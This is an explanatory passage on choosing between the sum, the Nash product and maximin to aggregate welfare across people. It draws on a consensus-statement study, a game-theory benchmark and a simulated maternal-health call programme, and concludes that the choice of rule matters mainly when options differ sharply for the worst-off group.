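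The agents could have shared the work by taking turns, which would have kept the total at 17 and given each agent an average of 3.4. But they had no way to agree on whose turn it was. In one version, each agent had a 35% chance of pulling the lever at the first step, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time. A planner who saw only the two totals might blame the loss on equality, even though taking turns would have prevented it.

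### Statements for a divided group

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested the choice of aggregator on people. They asked small groups in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then wrote 16 statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and an aggregator combined the predictions to pick one.

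The researchers picked statements by the sum, the Nash product and maximin, and asked the participants to rate them from 1 to 7. The statements picked by each rule did not score best on that rule when it was applied to the real ratings, as they should have if the aggregator mattered. The only statistically significant difference was that the statements picked by the sum had a higher minimum rating than the ones picked by maximin, which is the opposite of what would be expected.

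Bakker and colleagues think the reason may be that a statement with a high total usually pleases the least satisfied member too. The ratings from one group of four, who were asked whether to ban smoking in the home, illustrate this.

| How the team produced the statement | Ratings | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, picked by predicted sum | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 22 | 735 | 3 |
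| Trained model, no picking | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 16 | 192 | 2 |
| Untrained model with examples | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 14 | 108 | 2 |

The first statement is best under all three rules. When each statement's ratings are added from lowest to highest, the first statement has the highest running total at every step, so it ranks first for every ε of zero or more.

Prediction errors may also be why the statements chosen by maximin had a lower minimum agreement than those chosen by the sum. If the model underestimates one person's agreement with a good statement, maximin rejects that statement, whereas in a sum the error can partly cancel against errors about other people.

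Picking a statement helped, although the rule used to pick it made no clear difference. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 41% of rounds when the team picked it by predicted sum, compared with 32% when the same trained model wrote it without this step. So the predictions were accurate enough to find better statements, but perhaps not to distinguish between those that the three rules favour.

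### Games with one obvious best outcome

*GT-HarmBench* also found little difference between the rules. It tests language models in two-player games, using 1,535 scenarios that cover risks such as arms races and election manipulation. The sum, maximin and the Nash product gave the same best outcome in 90% of the scenarios, so the paper reports only how often models reach the outcome with the highest sum.

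The agreement comes largely from the choice of games. Both players face the same situation, and in most of the games the outcome with the highest total also gives them equal payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might get 5 if they cooperate, while a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 8 and leaves the partner with −6. Mutual cooperation has a higher total, minimum and product of gains than one-sided betrayal.

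All the disagreements are in Chicken. Suppose both drivers get 3 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do, so it ranks those outcomes equally. Maximin ranks the outcome where both swerve higher, because the worse-off driver gets 3 instead of 1. The Nash product also ranks it higher, by 169 to 165, if each driver's gain is measured from −10.

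The 90% is therefore weak evidence of how often the rules agree in real decisions. They could disagree far more often in a set of scenarios with many unequal players. On average, the 15 models tested reached the highest-total outcome in only 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. This suggests that, for the games covered, getting models to cooperate at all is a more pressing problem than choosing between the three rules.

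### Choosing whom to telephone

A health programme is a more realistic case because its priority groups compete for a fixed number of calls. Verma and colleagues simulated ARMMAN's telephone calls to mothers, and their system chose its reward function using the sum, the Nash product or the minimum. Each simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Each request named two groups to prioritise.

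The researchers measured how much each priority group's engagement with the health messages improved, averaged over 12 requests and 15 simulated programmes. Choosing by the sum instead of the minimum greatly changed the two groups' combined improvement, but had much less effect on the improvement of the group that gained less. In individual cases, the two rules often led to very different choices, and the minimum gave more balanced results. The Nash product did about as well as the sum, or slightly worse, on both measures.

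The Nash product didn't do better than the sum for the group that gained less, possibly because the system chose reward functions by one set of scores and the researchers judged the results by another. The system's scores came from reward functions that a language model had written to represent each half of the request. The researchers counted only the mothers at the extreme end of each category, such as those in the lowest income band. The two sets of scores don't always match, so a choice that was balanced by the system's scores could be less balanced in the final results.

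Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the scores cause only a limited loss of welfare. If every estimated score is between 90% and 111% of the true one, the chosen reward function achieves at least 81% of the best possible welfare. Multiplying all scores by a number multiplies their average, geometric mean and minimum by the same number. The estimated welfare of the chosen function is therefore at most 1/0.9 times its true welfare, and the estimated welfare of the best function is at least 0.9 times its true welfare, which gives the bound of 0.9², or 81%. The guarantee is the same for all three rules, but it describes the worst case, and in practice a sum may be less affected by independent errors.

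All three rules did significantly better than having a language model choose the reward function directly. The language model sometimes chose a function that was worse for both priority groups than another available option, or that harmed one of them, which no sensible aggregator would do.

Adding components to the sum also had a large effect. When the system prioritises low-income mothers, it may unintentionally take calls away from well-educated ones. Verma and colleagues therefore added a score for leaving the distribution over other characteristics unchanged. This reduced their measure of unintended shifts from 0.32 to 0.10 without reducing the improvement for the priority groups. Leaving an affected group out of the objective may matter more than the choice between the sum and the product.

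### When the choice of rule matters

In these studies, the choice of aggregator mattered most when the option with the highest total left somebody with almost nothing. In Clean Up, a group can gather many apples while one member only cleans. But in the consensus experiment, when most of the group liked a statement, the remaining member seldom hated it. Before debating the value of ε, a developer can check whether the aggregator matters by ranking the available models under the sum, the Nash product and maximin. If the same model comes first under all three, the choice of aggregator doesn't affect which model is selected.

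It also matters whether the same component loses every time. In Escape Room, the agents that pulled the lever in one episode pulled it in all of them, so their average returns stayed low. If the roles had rotated, the averages would have been equal, and both the sum and the Nash product would have favoured the most productive group. An assistant that is always worse in a particular language is like the agents with fixed roles, whereas occasional mistakes that affect all users are like rotating roles.

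The options also have to be different enough for the rules to disagree. Mohamed and colleagues found large differences when they compared several types of agent, but few when they tuned a single type. Bakker and colleagues generated all their statements with one model that had read the same opinions. If a company trains one model and compares its last few saved versions, every rule may pick the same version, because no version treats the worst-off group much better than the others do.

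Finally, the measurements must be accurate enough to show who gains. Mohamed and colleagues could count every apple, but Bakker and colleagues had to predict people's opinions, and Sharma and Wilder's planner had to rely on gains predicted from a few hundred cases. If the model's predictions of a group's level are often wrong by a point, and the best options for that group differ by half a point, maximin will often pick the wrong one. Collecting better data on the worst-off group may then help that group more than giving it a larger weight.
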